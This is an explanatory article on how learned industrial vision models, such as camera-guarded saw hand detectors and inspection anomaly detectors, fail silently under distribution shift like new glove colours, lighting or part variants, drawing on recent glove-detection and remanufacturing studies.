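# Distribution shift in industrial vision systems: how new glove colours and other unlisted conditions cause silent failure

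## How a factory camera system fails without an alarm

Machine vision is the use of cameras and software to inspect products, guide robots or guard machines. Older systems used rules that an engineer wrote by hand, such as a limit on brightness or a template to match. Many newer ones use a learned model. The developer collects photographs, marks the objects of interest in each, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model until its output agrees with the marks. Such a model handles more variety than hand-written rules, but it is reliable only on images roughly like those it was trained on, and nobody can find the exact limit by examining the model. A difference between the training images and the images in use is called distribution shift. It may be harmless, but it may also cause a silent failure, in which the model misses an object it was built to find with no error, alarm or drop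 in reported confidence.

A dimension saw is a sliding table saw that joiners use to cut panels to size. In one safety system, a camera looks down on the table and a model finds the operator's hands so that the blade stops when one comes near. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) and *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan, 2026), both from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, study this case. In an interview published by Altendorf as *World First*, the managing director of a saw maker cites figures from the German accident insurers of up to 120 reportable circular-saw accidents a month in Germany, with hands affected in 95% of them. Suppose a developer trained the model on bare hands and a few yellow gloves, and it passed its acceptance test. One morning the storeroom has no yellow gloves left,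 so a worker puts on blue ones.

### From the image to the stop signal

*Powered Saw Hand Detection and Control* (2025), a patent application for a camera-guarded saw, describes each step from image to blade. The controller passes an image to a detector. The suggested detector is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast models that process the entire image in one pass. It returns candidate boxes, each with a rectangle, a class label such as "hand", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The same model produces both the box and the score, and no second instrument checks the score.

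The detector often draws several overlapping boxes around one hand. *YOLO26* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to keep the box with the highest score and delete any other that overlaps it too much. The newest YOLO models can skip this step and output a single box per object, with up to 300 boxes per image according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026).

The software then discards any box that scores below a confidence threshold. Ultralytics, which develops the widely used YOLO software, sets this threshold at 0.25 by default, and Steckhan and colleagues ran their saw detector at 0.5. Finally, the controller compares the remaining boxes with a keep-out area around the blade. In the patent application, a hand in the outer warning zone sets off a tone and a yellow light, and a hand in the inner danger zone stops the motor.

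In an invented example with bare hands, the detector puts a box on the left hand with a score of 0.93, one on the right hand at 0.91 and one on a knot in the wood at 0.12. A threshold of 0.5 removes the knot and keeps the hands. With blue gloves, the best box on the right hand scores 0.31, so the software discards it too. A threshold of 0.25 would have kept it but caused more false stops. With some other glove, the detector may produce no usable box on the hand, in which case no threshold would detect the hand.

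If the detector misses both hands, the controller receives an empty list, just as it does when nobody is at the saw. The indicator light in *Powered Saw Hand Detection and Control* turns green when the controller finds no hand in a keep-out area, so a worker whose gloves the detector missed would see green with his fingers beside the blade. The inventors claim that their detector works across glove colours and credit training images that show hands in varied scenes, so the claim depends on how good that collection of images is.

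When an ordinary fault, such as a broken cable or a hung program, stops frames from arriving, a simple timer can stop the blade. But a missed hand doesn't change the frame rate, the processor load or the error log. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses "silent failure" in this sense, for a detector that confidently returns an empty result although objects are present.

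Average confidence does not reveal the miss either, because the software can only average over the boxes it has drawn. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran MediaPipe Hands, a ready-made hand model from Google, on 3,591 real images from a saw workstation. It found a hand in only 41% of them, yet the mean confidence of the hands it did find was 0.965. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether a low top score in a frame warns of a missed object, using an automated-driving detector that works from laser-scanner data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the top score reached 0.436, slightly worse than chance. Their likely explanation is that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so more opportunities for one high score. The figure does not carry over to camera images of a saw, but the reasoning does. If the detector finds a bare hand on the table and misses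 a gloved one, the top score is still 0.93.

When a detector misses a glove because of its colour, it misses it in long runs of frames, because the glove, lamp and camera stay the same. Many systems add a tracker, a program that keeps track of an object through a few missed frames, but it can't help if the detector never found the hand in the first place. The tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) loses a car after nine consecutive misses. If misses fell at random, a detector that overlooks 40% of objects would miss nine frames in a row only about once in 3,800 attempts, but long runs are more common when the cause of the miss persists. The drill-press guard in *YOLO Based Safety System for a Drill Press* (Abdelkader, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) takes 85 milliseconds from one frame to the next, or about twelve images a second. At that rate, nine frames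 last about three quarters of a second, in which a hand moving at one metre a second covers three quarters of a metre.

### A changed appearance and a new kind of object

Developers commonly assume that the images in training, testing and use all come from one distribution, meaning roughly the same mix of scenes in the same proportions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, distinguishes two main ways this assumption fails.

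In a *covariate shift*, the frequency of each kind of image x, written p(x), changes, but the correct label y for a given image, written p(y|x), stays the same. The blue glove causes a covariate shift because the image is new but the correct label is still "hand". The same kind of shift occurs when a system trained on daytime images is used at night.

In a *semantic shift* the labels themselves change, most simply because a new kind of object appears. An operator might start using a push block with a moulded grip that the system's designers did not anticipate. An inspection system trained only on scratches and dents might receive an image of a crack.

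Everyone already knows how the saw should respond to the glove, so the developer only needs images of it. But before anyone can build or approve a system that handles the push block, somebody must decide whether the saw should stop for it.

Hodge and colleagues trace covariate shifts to faults such as a blurred lens or a loose camera mount, changes in the surroundings, use outside the intended setting, and gaps in the data where some scenes were too costly or too dangerous to record. Such gaps are a serious problem at a saw, because photographing thousands of gloved fingers next to a running blade is dangerous. Public datasets do not fill the gap because, according to Bhardwaj and colleagues, they mostly show bare hands making gestures, whereas a glove covers the creases, knuckles and fingernails that hand detectors rely on.

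A written list of the conditions under which the system should work, here called the operating conditions list, helps to locate the fault. Standards use the term operational design domain (ODD) for these conditions. If the list at the saw includes only bare hands and yellow gloves, the blue glove is an unlisted condition, and the supplier never promised that the system would cope with it. If the list says "hands, bare or gloved" but the training images contain only yellow gloves, the supplier's promise covers the blue glove but the training data does not. Hodge and colleagues add that the model may fail to learn a case that was in the data, because training settled on whatever gave the best overall score. The worker sees the same green light in all three cases, but each needs a different repair.

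### Recall, precision and mAP

To measure a detector, testers run it on images in which people have already drawn the true boxes. A predicted box that matches a true one is a true positive, a predicted box that matches nothing is a false positive, and a true box without a match is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real hands that the detector finds. One minus recall is the miss rate.
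- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of the detector's boxes that really contain a hand.

Testers decide whether two boxes match by their overlap, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 100 pixels square, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 8,000 pixels out of 12,000, an overlap of 0.67. The detector has found the hand if the test uses the common requirement of 0.5. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on aircraft landing by camera, uses a stricter 0.7, under which the same box would count as both a miss and a false alarm.

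Lowering the confidence threshold lets more boxes through, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Mean average precision, or mAP, summarises this trade-off as one number from 0 to 1. For each class of object, the tester moves the threshold through its whole range, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. The mAP is the average of these areas over all classes. mAP@0.5 requires an overlap of only 0.5 with the true box, so it accepts loosely placed boxes. The stricter mAP@0.5:0.95 averages over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so it rewards tightly placed ones.

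Research papers compare detectors by mAP, which works well enough for that purpose. But mAP covers every confidence threshold, while the machine on the factory floor runs at one, so a good mAP does not show how many hands the detector will miss at 0.5. mAP also depends on how tightly the boxes fit, and the link between tightness and safety is uncertain. A loose box that reaches into the danger zone still stops the blade, while a fairly tight one that leaves out the fingertips may not.

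Recall is the most important figure at the saw, but it can be measured only on images where somebody has marked the real hands. Nobody does this on the running line, so the plant no longer knows the system's recall after the acceptance test.

### What each error costs

A miss at the saw can take off a finger, while a false stop spoils a cut and annoys the operator. A low threshold is therefore better, but if it is so low that the saw stops for every knot in the wood, the operator has a reason to switch the guard off. Zimmermann and colleagues identify this problem, alarm fatigue, as a key challenge for monitoring systems that react to anything unusual.

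In inspection, a false accept lets a defective part through, and a false reject throws out a good part or sends it back for a second look. Which error is worse depends on the part. A false accept on a brake component may be as serious as failing to detect a worker's hand. On decorative trim, a false accept means a complaint and a refund, and a high rate of false rejects could well cost more.

Yatbaz and colleagues recommend that users of their failure monitor set its threshold according to how serious a missed error is compared with a false alarm. The same rule suits a detector, but a plant will find it hard to apply fairly. Staff notice false stops and false rejects at once, because the saw stands still or the reject bin fills, but they don't learn of misses and false accepts until someone is injured or a customer complains. Day-to-day experience therefore leads them to raise the threshold,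 which causes more silent failures.

A detector can miss many objects even at a threshold that looks moderate. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a large YOLOv8 model on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and at a threshold of 0.5 it found 64.3% of the people. Many of those people are small or half hidden, unlike a typical hand under an overhead camera. But the model had trained on images from the same collection, so it missed over a third of the people even without a distribution shift.

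### An average that hides the gloves

The following figures are invented. An acceptance test contains 1,000 hands, of which 950 are bare and 50 wear gloves. The detector finds 99% of the bare hands and 60% of the gloved ones. Its overall recall is

(950 × 0.99 + 50 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 0.97,

and a test report with that number on the first page would look reassuring. Of the roughly 30 hands that the detector missed, 20 wore gloves, although gloves made up only one hand in twenty.

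Then the plant makes gloves compulsory. The detector and its scores on each kind of hand stay the same, but every hand is now gloved, and the detector handles gloved hands badly.

| Share of hands in gloves | Overall recall | Hands missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 10 |
| 5% (the acceptance test) | 0.97 | 30 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 205 |
| 100% (after the switch) | 0.60 | 400 |

The miss rate has risen more than thirteenfold overnight. A weak result on gloves is also plausible. Steckhan and colleagues found that recall fell by 0.27 when they painted cut-resistant gloves onto hands in images of saws.

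Overall recall is an average weighted by how often each condition occurs in the test. Whoever collected the images determines those weights, which may not match how often the conditions occur in the plant next year. In the example, a detector that missed every gloved hand would still score 0.94, enough to meet a pass mark of 0.94. If the test included no gloved hands, its overall recall would rise to 0.99.

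The validation images that Bhardwaj and colleagues received with their saw data show only bare hands. They used these images to choose the final version of each model, so that choice could not take gloves into account. They did score the models separately on a test set of real gloved hands. Yatbaz and colleagues give separate recalls for frames with and without a missed object, because only about 15% of their test frames contain one and a monitor can do well on one group while failing badly on the other. A buyer can likewise ask for the saw system's recall under each listed condition, at the threshold the machine will use, with the number of hands behind each figure.

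## What gloves do to a hand detector

A hand detector may miss a gloved hand because most of the hands in its training photographs were bare. The glove barely changes the hand's size or position, and anyone watching can still see that it is a hand.

### How a glove lowers the score

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, to reduce the total error on the labelled photographs. This gives more influence to any visual cue that helps distinguish hands from the rest of the scene. For bare hands, useful cues include skin colour, creases, knuckles, fingernails, the outline of the fingers against the table, and surroundings such as a sleeve. Nobody chooses these cues, and nothing in the training procedure favours the ones that remain when a worker puts on a glove.

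In use, the detector combines the evidence at each place in the image into a number z and converts it into a score with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and larger values bring the score closer to 1. The figures below are invented, but they reproduce the scores of 0.93 and 0.31 from the earlier blue-glove example. A real network combines far more cues in more complicated ways. The offset is negative because most places in an image contain no hand.

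| Hand in the image | Colour | Creases and nails | Outline | Surroundings | Offset | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.8 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| Yellow glove | 1.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Blue glove | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.8 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Blue glove on a blue-grey surface | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 | 0.14 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the software keeps the boxes on the bare hand and the yellow glove and discards both boxes on blue gloves. Every glove covers the creases and nails. The yellow glove scores above the threshold only because its colour is closer to skin and the training set contained a few like it. The colour of the blue gloves doesn't raise their scores, and on a blue-grey surface their edges are also faint, so the outline adds less to the score.

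By the same arithmetic, a detector may work under one change and fail when a second is added. Suppose a slight blur hides the creases and nails of a bare hand, lowering z from 2.6 to 1.2 and the score from 0.93 to 0.77, which still passes comfortably. Suppose a coloured lamp also lowers z by 1.4 because it makes the skin look less like skin. Either change alone gives a score of 0.77, but together they give 0.45 and the detector misses the hand, so testing each change separately would not reveal the failure.

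How much the outline helps depends on the background. Sharma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Collection of a Human Robot Collaboration Dataset for Cooperative Assembly*, filmed people and a robot arm working in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves fixed to its openings. They note that models have difficulty separating the white gloves from their white toolbox. They also had people stack wooden Jenga blocks because the blocks resemble fingers in shape, size and colour. Grushko, Chlebek and colleagues (2023), in *HADR*, tested several models on work gloves in a cluttered industrial setting. The models had the most trouble with white gloves and hands that blended into the background, and all of them did well when the hand's colour stood out.

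At a saw, the background is often the workpiece, which changes from job to job. A white glove may be easy to find on dark walnut but hard to find on a white laminated board, even with the same detector and lamp.

### Shortcut learning

Skin colour is a reliable sign of a hand only when hands are bare. A model's reliance on this kind of cue is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. One example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. Another is a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying which of several hospitals a scan came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and using how common pneumonia was there. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

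Geirhos and colleagues also ran a small experiment that shows how an ordinary test can miss a shortcut. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape.

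Unlike grass, skin colour is a property of the object itself, in this case a bare hand. Geirhos and colleagues describe a closer parallel, in which standard image classifiers depend so heavily on texture that they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Texture is part of an elephant's appearance, but these classifiers largely ignore shape.

A hand detector could likewise learn to find "a skin-coloured object with creases" or "a jointed object with fingers". Both rules work on bare hands, so no test on bare hands can show which one the detector follows. Collecting ten thousand more images of bare hands wouldn't help either, because both rules would fit them equally well. Geirhos and colleagues warn that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts. A few dozen images of gloved hands would begin to distinguish the two rules.

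Bare hands can be affected too. Sharma and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that the networks behind most real-time hand segmentation may rely too much on pixel colour, and that people of colour could be at risk if the training data contain too few of them. Buyers who ask about glove colours should also ask about skin tones.

### A test at a dimension saw

In a June 2026 study, Bhardwaj and colleagues at the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) measured the effect of gloves at a real machine. The Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation (IPA) had recorded the images with a fixed camera at one dimension saw and divided them into three sets.

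| Set | Images | Images with gloves | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6,507 | 911 | adjusting the weights |
| Validation | 2,085 | none | choosing which saved version of the model to keep |
| Test | 3,591 | 1,000, also scored separately | measuring the result |

Gloves appear in 14% of the training images, so this case is milder than one involving a kind of glove the detector was never trained on.

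The team ran six experiments, labelled A to F, with YOLOv8n, the smallest model in its series. The model started from weights pretrained on general photographs. The team repeated each training experiment three times with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix chance elements such as image order.

In experiment A, the team trained the detector on the real images. On the standard test set, which contains both bare and gloved hands, its mAP@0.5 was 0.867, its precision was 0.920 and its recall was 0.809, so it missed about one hand in five. In experiment B, the team tested the same models on the 1,000 gloved images without retraining. The mAP@0.5 fell to 0.740, and the stricter mAP@0.5:0.95 fell from 0.617 to 0.312.

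The first measure fell by about 15% and the stricter one by about half. The detector usually still drew a box near the gloved hand, but the box fitted badly. Suppose a hand is 200 mm long and the box covers its full width but only the 110 mm nearest the wrist. The overlap is 110/200 = 0.55, which counts as a detection under mAP@0.5, although 90 mm of finger lie outside the box. A controller that measures from the box to the blade would overestimate the hand's distance by up to 90 mm. Boxes that are too large also lower the score, but they make the hand seem closer to the blade than it is, which is the safer error.

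The published comparison probably also understates the gap between gloved and bare hands, because the standard test set includes the 1,000 gloved images, which lower its score. If mAP were a simple average over images, the other 2,591 would have to score about 0.92 to give 0.867 overall, and about 0.73 on the stricter measure. These figures are rough because mAP does not average this way.

Across the three training runs, mAP@0.5 varied more on gloved images (standard deviation 0.076) than on the full test set (0.036). The fall of 0.127 in mAP@0.5 is less than twice the standard deviation on gloved images. The fall on the stricter measure is several times larger than this kind of variation, so it is the more reliable result.

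The scatter matters to a buyer because a plant installs one trained model, not the average of three. Two versions trained on the same data with the same procedure could easily differ by 0.1 on gloves. This is probably because the team chose which version to keep by its score on bare hands, and versions that score equally well on bare hands may differ widely on gloves.

Experiment B also tested the detector on altered copies of all 3,591 test images, in which SemProbe, an inpainting tool from the same group, had redrawn the hands with accessories. On these copies the mAP@0.5 was only 0.394. SemProbe left the background almost unchanged, so the drop must come from the changed hands.

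But the loss is about 3.7 times the loss on real gloves, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the painted images overstate the problem. They found that the redrawn hands have a strong signature that a machine can detect. The tool may also have moved some fingers, but the redrawn images kept the original true boxes, so a correct box on a redrawn hand could count as a poor fit.

### Few hands found, at high confidence

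Bhardwaj and colleagues tested MediaPipe Hands without training it on any pictures of the saw. It found a hand in only 41% of the real test images, yet its mean confidence was 0.965. An engineer who saw only the confidence would conclude that the system was working almost perfectly.

The mean covers only the hands that MediaPipe found. The team had set MediaPipe to reject any palm that scored below 0.5, so the mean could not fall below 0.5 however many hands MediaPipe missed. If every image without a detection counted as zero, the mean would be about 0.40 (0.414 × 0.965). Nobody can make that correction on a running line, because some of the images without a detection contain no hand.

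Mean confidence fell only slightly on the painted copies, although detection got worse. MediaPipe found a hand in 31% of them, about a quarter fewer than among the real images, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.965 to 0.932. If a plant had set an alarm for a mean below 0.9, it would not have gone off for either set.

The 41% measures more than the effect of gloves. MediaPipe found no hands in about 2,100 real images, but the gloves subset contains only 1,000 images, so at least about 1,100 of the misses came from outside it. If that subset holds all the gloved test images, something else must explain those misses, perhaps the camera angle, the distance, or hands half hidden by the workpiece.

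The figure may also overstate how well MediaPipe did. The 3,591 images contain 5,884 labelled hands, and an image counts as a success even if MediaPipe finds one hand and misses the other. The test still shows that a ready-made detector can fail on most images from a workstation while its reported scores stay high.

### Three ways of retraining the detector

The obvious repair is to train on more gloved hands, but such photographs are scarce. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore used SemProbe to make a painted copy of each of the 6,507 training images. *GlovEgo-HOI* (2026) starts from the same shortage of labelled industrial images and adds generated protective equipment to real photographs. The BAuA team tried three training schedules:

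- Experiment C trained on real and painted images together, then fine-tuned on the real images alone. The fine-tuning used a learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, a tenth as large as before.
- Experiment D trained on painted images only.
- Experiment E trained on real images, then on real and painted images together, and finally on the real gloved images alone. The team cut the learning rate to a tenth at each new stage.

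Experiment F involved no training and compared the results of the others.

| Training | Standard test, mAP@0.5 | Standard test, mAP@0.5:0.95 | Gloves, mAP@0.5 | Gloves, mAP@0.5:0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only (A, tested on gloves in B) | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Real and painted, then real (C) | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Painted only (D) | 0.72 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Real, then real and painted, then real gloves (E) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

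The detector in Experiment D was trained without any unaltered photographs from the saw, and it reached 83% of the baseline's mAP@0.5 on the standard test. The painted hands therefore contain much of what a detector needs, but one trained on them alone would be clearly worse, and Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend them only as a supplement.

Experiment C was best at finding gloved hands, with an mAP@0.5 of 0.921 on gloves, which is higher than the baseline's score on the full test set. However, its boxes fit gloved hands hardly better than before. Experiment E produced the best fit on gloves, but its score of 0.374 is still far below the 0.628 that the same models reach on the standard test. A system trained either way would miss fewer gloved hands but might still misjudge where the fingertips end.

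Bhardwaj and colleagues expect that fixing this will require better painted images, not just changes to the training schedule. The cause could also be how the team chose which version of the detector to keep. In the final stage of experiment E, the detector trained only on gloved hands, but the team still used the bare-handed validation images to make that choice. They may have passed over a version that detected gloved hands better. A validation set with gloved hands would be easy to try before anyone builds a better image generator.

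The gains on gloves are large, but with three runs each they fall short of statistical significance. The team compared the experiments seed by seed with a paired t-test, which computes

t = (mean difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √n),

where n is the number of pairs, here three. From t follows the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two training methods were in truth equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. With only three pairs, the mean gain must be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences to meet that standard. The ratio was 1.83 for experiment C and 1.08 for experiment E, which gives p-values of 0.087 and 0.203.

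The retraining may have worked despite these values. A gain of 0.181 in mAP@0.5, from 0.740 to 0.921, would matter a great deal at a saw, and a few more runs might well confirm it. But more runs would only average out the randomness in training, and all the images would still come from one saw and one camera.

The experiments also trained for different lengths of time. Experiment A made at most 75 passes through its 6,507 images, while the first stage of experiment C made up to 225 passes through twice as many, so it could process about six times as many images in total. The score on the standard test also rose, from 0.867 to 0.954, even though most images in that test are outside the gloves subset. Longer training may therefore account for part of the improvement that appears to come from the painted accessories. Training on the real images alone for equally long would show how much.

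### Separating the colour from the glove

A glove changes the colour of a hand, hides its creases and nails, and makes the fingers thicker. The study at the saw measured the combined effect of these changes. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not vary glove colour as a separate factor, so their results cannot show how a blue glove compares with a yellow one. Other glove tests help narrow down the cause but give little direct evidence about colour.

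Jalayer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Human-Hand Segmentation*, filmed people working beside an industrial robot arm, with and without gloves. Their segmentation models mark each pixel as hand or background instead of drawing boxes. The score is the overlap between the marked pixels and the true ones. A model trained on EgoHands, a public collection of bare hands in everyday settings, scored 0.361 on one operator's bare hands and 0.184 on gloved hands. A model trained on the glovebox images of Sharma and colleagues, which include gloves, scored 0.479 on bare hands and 0.465 on gloved hands.

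The two models used different cameras, so their scores are not directly comparable, but each model's camera and workplace were the same with and without gloves. The result suggests that gloved hands are not inherently much harder to detect, and that the problem arises when the training data doesn't include them. There were only 20 images per condition and camera, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

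Jalayer and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were on the pixels that really belonged to hands. They used entropy, which for one pixel is

E = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)],

where p is the model's probability for "hand". With natural logarithms, E is 0.69 when p is 50%, the most uncertain case, and only about 0.10 when p is 2%. A model that is sure a glove is background therefore has low entropy there, even though it is wrong. For the EgoHands model, the average on hand pixels was 0.223 without gloves and 0.211 with them. Its accuracy had halved and its uncertainty had not risen. Jalayer and colleagues conclude that such models label hand pixels as background with high confidence, which is a silent failure at the scale of single pixels.

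By contrast, a model trained on the synthetic hands of Grushko and colleagues, which have random colours and textures, became less certain on gloved hands. Its entropy on hand pixels rose from 0.261 to 0.329, while its overlap fell by a third, from 0.419 to 0.279. Whether a model becomes less certain on gloved hands therefore seems to depend on its training data.

In one of their example images, two operators wear gloves and hold their hands in unusual positions. The EgoHands model marked a few pixels on the forearms, parts of the robot arm and the wooden handle of a hammer, but not the gloved hands. A model that relies on the colour and texture of skin might well produce this result. However, the model trained on randomly coloured hands also marked the hammer handle as a hand, so the handle's shape may have played a part.

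Another study shows how easily a change of scene can be mistaken for an effect of gloves. In *RoHan*, Papo, Gershov and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv8 on EgoHands, and it detected 94.7% of the hands in held-out EgoHands images. It detected only 44.7% in recordings of simulated bowel surgery, where everyone wore gloves, and 47.1% in OneHand10K, a public collection of single hands in varied settings. Recall therefore fell almost as far on other photographs without surgical gloves as it did on the surgical recordings. When Papo and colleagues painted gloves onto the EgoHands images and retrained the detector, recall on the simulated surgery did not improve: it was 43.4%.

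In these recordings, the surgeons wore white gloves and the assistants wore blue ones in front of the same cameras. Papo and colleagues could have roughly compared the two colours, but they report one score for both. Grushko and colleagues come closest to a comparison. They observe that MediaPipe detected red and yellow gloves more readily than green ones, but they judged this by eye from its predictions and did not count misses for each colour.

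The claim that a change of glove colour alone can make a detector miss a hand therefore rests mainly on what researchers know about shortcuts in general. It is plausible, but the studies described here neither measure nor contradict it. A direct test would compare recall across several colours of the same model of glove, with the same hands, table and lamp. Without such a test, a plant cannot treat a good result with yellow gloves as evidence about blue ones. It also cannot assume that going back to yellow will fix the misses, since the cause may be the covered creases or the colour of the board underneath.

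## What new lighting and new part variants do to inspection cameras

Like a hand detector, an inspection camera depends on its training images, but a change in the plant can make it fail in either direction, by accepting defective parts or rejecting good ones. Which happens first depends largely on how the developer built the model.

A defect classifier learns from labelled photographs of good parts and known defects, then sorts each new image into classes such as "OK" and "not OK". An anomaly detector learns from photographs of good parts alone and flags whatever differs from them. Anomaly detectors suit factories that have thousands of good parts but hardly any defective ones.

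### Defect classifiers on unfamiliar parts

A classifier gives an image a higher "not OK" score when it contains the visual cues that marked defects in training. If those defects were scratches and dents, a crack may show none of the same cues, so the score can stay low and the cracked part can pass. A new part variant can cause both false rejects and missed defects, because a harmless edge may resemble a defect on the old part, and familiar damage may look different on a new surface.

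Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, measured how well classifiers work on unfamiliar parts. Remanufacturing restores worn products to like-new condition, so its inspectors see many kinds of parts and damage. The team took apart two car gearboxes, an automatic from a BMW and a manual from a Mini, and photographed 46 parts tooth by tooth. They cut the photographs into 15,588 patches and labelled 8,334 OK and 7,254 not OK. They accepted light scratches and small pits, but not large pits, notches or corrosion.

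They then divided the same patches into training and test sets in four ways.

| Split | What is new in the test images |
|---|---|
| Random | Nothing, since the same parts appear in training |
| By camera setting | The side of the gear teeth |
| By part | The part, with identical parts kept in the same set |
| By component category | The whole category, such as splines or synchroniser collars |

Bauer and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

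F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On the random split, every fully trained model had an average F1 above 0.96. On unseen component categories, the averages were between 0.63 and 0.71. Labelling every patch in the dataset "not OK" would give a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.64. The comparison is rough because the test categories contain different shares of worn patches, but the classifiers seem to have learned little that carried over to a new kind of component. Larger models brought no clear benefit.

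Bauer and colleagues found examples of both worn parts that a model accepted and good parts that it rejected, two kinds of error that the F1 score does not separate. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a model's output. They suggest that the model may not have detected the signs of wear in one misjudged patch. In another, it reacted to irregularities on a slightly worn cast surface that the team had judged still OK.

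Shortcut learning may also have contributed. For most types of gearbox part, either almost all the examples were good or almost all were worn, so a model could do well by identifying the part and ignoring its condition. The team added a term to the training objective that pulls the features of all good patches together, whatever component they show, and pushes them away from those of worn patches. For one standard model, this raised the average on unseen categories from about 0.71 to 0.76. Most of the gain came from synchroniser bodies. The model still did badly on splines and became slightly worse on synchroniser collars and rings.

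A supplier who sets aside a random tenth of the images for the acceptance test is using the easiest of these four splits, which measures performance only on the parts the plant makes today. If the plant expects a new variant next year, a more useful test leaves all images of one existing variant out of training and then tests the classifier on them.

### How an anomaly detector scores a part

Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, sets out the calculation behind a common type of anomaly detector. A pretrained image model divides the photograph into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and describes each patch by 384 numbers, called features. The developer runs photographs of good parts through this model and stores all the resulting features in a memory, M. In use, the software compares each patch of a new part with the most similar patch in the memory:

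a = min ‖z − m‖, taken over all m in M.

Here z stands for the features of the new patch, m for those of a stored patch, and ‖z − m‖ for the straight-line distance between them. Muhamath then averages the five highest patch scores to score the whole image, so a small defect can raise that score even if the rest of the part is perfect. The plant rejects parts whose score exceeds a threshold. PatchCore, a detector that appears in most comparisons, works the same way but stores only a selection of the good patches.

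An invented example uses two features per patch instead of 384. The memory holds two good patches, at (2.0, 1.0) and (3.0, 1.0). A good patch on a new part lies at (2.1, 1.0), so its score is 0.1. A scratched patch lies at (2.3, 1.4), so its score is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Under a new lamp, the good patch on the new part moves to (2.4, 1.3), and its score rises to √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, the same as the scratched patch's.

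The score measures only how far a patch is from its closest match in the memory. A new part variant raises the score, as the lamp does, because an added hole or a different surface finish has no counterpart in the memory either.

An anomaly detector therefore tends to fail visibly when conditions change. Good parts pile up in the reject bin and somebody investigates. This reaction is safer than a classifier's silent failure, but it may not last.

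### How raising the threshold hides defects

In another invented example, an inspection system under its old lamp scores good parts 0.2 to 0.3, a fine scratch 0.6, a dent 0.9 and a crack 1.2. The threshold is 0.5, so the system sorts every part correctly.

The new lamp shifts the features by 0.6 to 0.9, depending on how the light hits each part. If we assume for simplicity that the shift is at right angles to the changes that defects cause, the new score is √(old score² + shift²).

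| Part | Score, old lamp | Score, new lamp | New lamp, threshold 1.0 | Old lamp again, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2–0.3 | 0.63–0.95 | accepted | accepted |
| Fine scratch | 0.6 | 0.85–1.08 | often accepted | accepted |
| Dent | 0.9 | 1.08–1.27 | rejected | accepted |
| Crack | 1.2 | 1.34–1.50 | rejected | rejected |

At the old threshold of 0.5, the system now rejects every good part. This halts the line, so somebody raises the threshold to 1.0. The false rejects stop, but many parts with fine scratches now pass, because the lamp raised the scores of good parts more than those of defective ones and the two groups overlap. Anyone checking only the reject bin would think the problem was solved.

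A month later the plant refits the original type of lamp. Nobody lowers the threshold, since nothing seems wrong, and dented parts now pass unnoticed, whereas the earlier false rejects were visible. An intermittent disturbance has the same effect. If afternoon sun causes false rejects and the plant raises the threshold to stop them, it also inspects the morning's parts at the higher threshold, so defective ones can pass.

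The studies in this section do not document a plant raising its threshold in this way; that step is an inference from the pressure that false rejects put on a production line. Muhamath did measure the conditions that lead to it, in a test on photographs of bottles. The threshold was low enough to reject 5% of good bottles. After Muhamath added artificial noise to the pictures, the detector rejected all of them.

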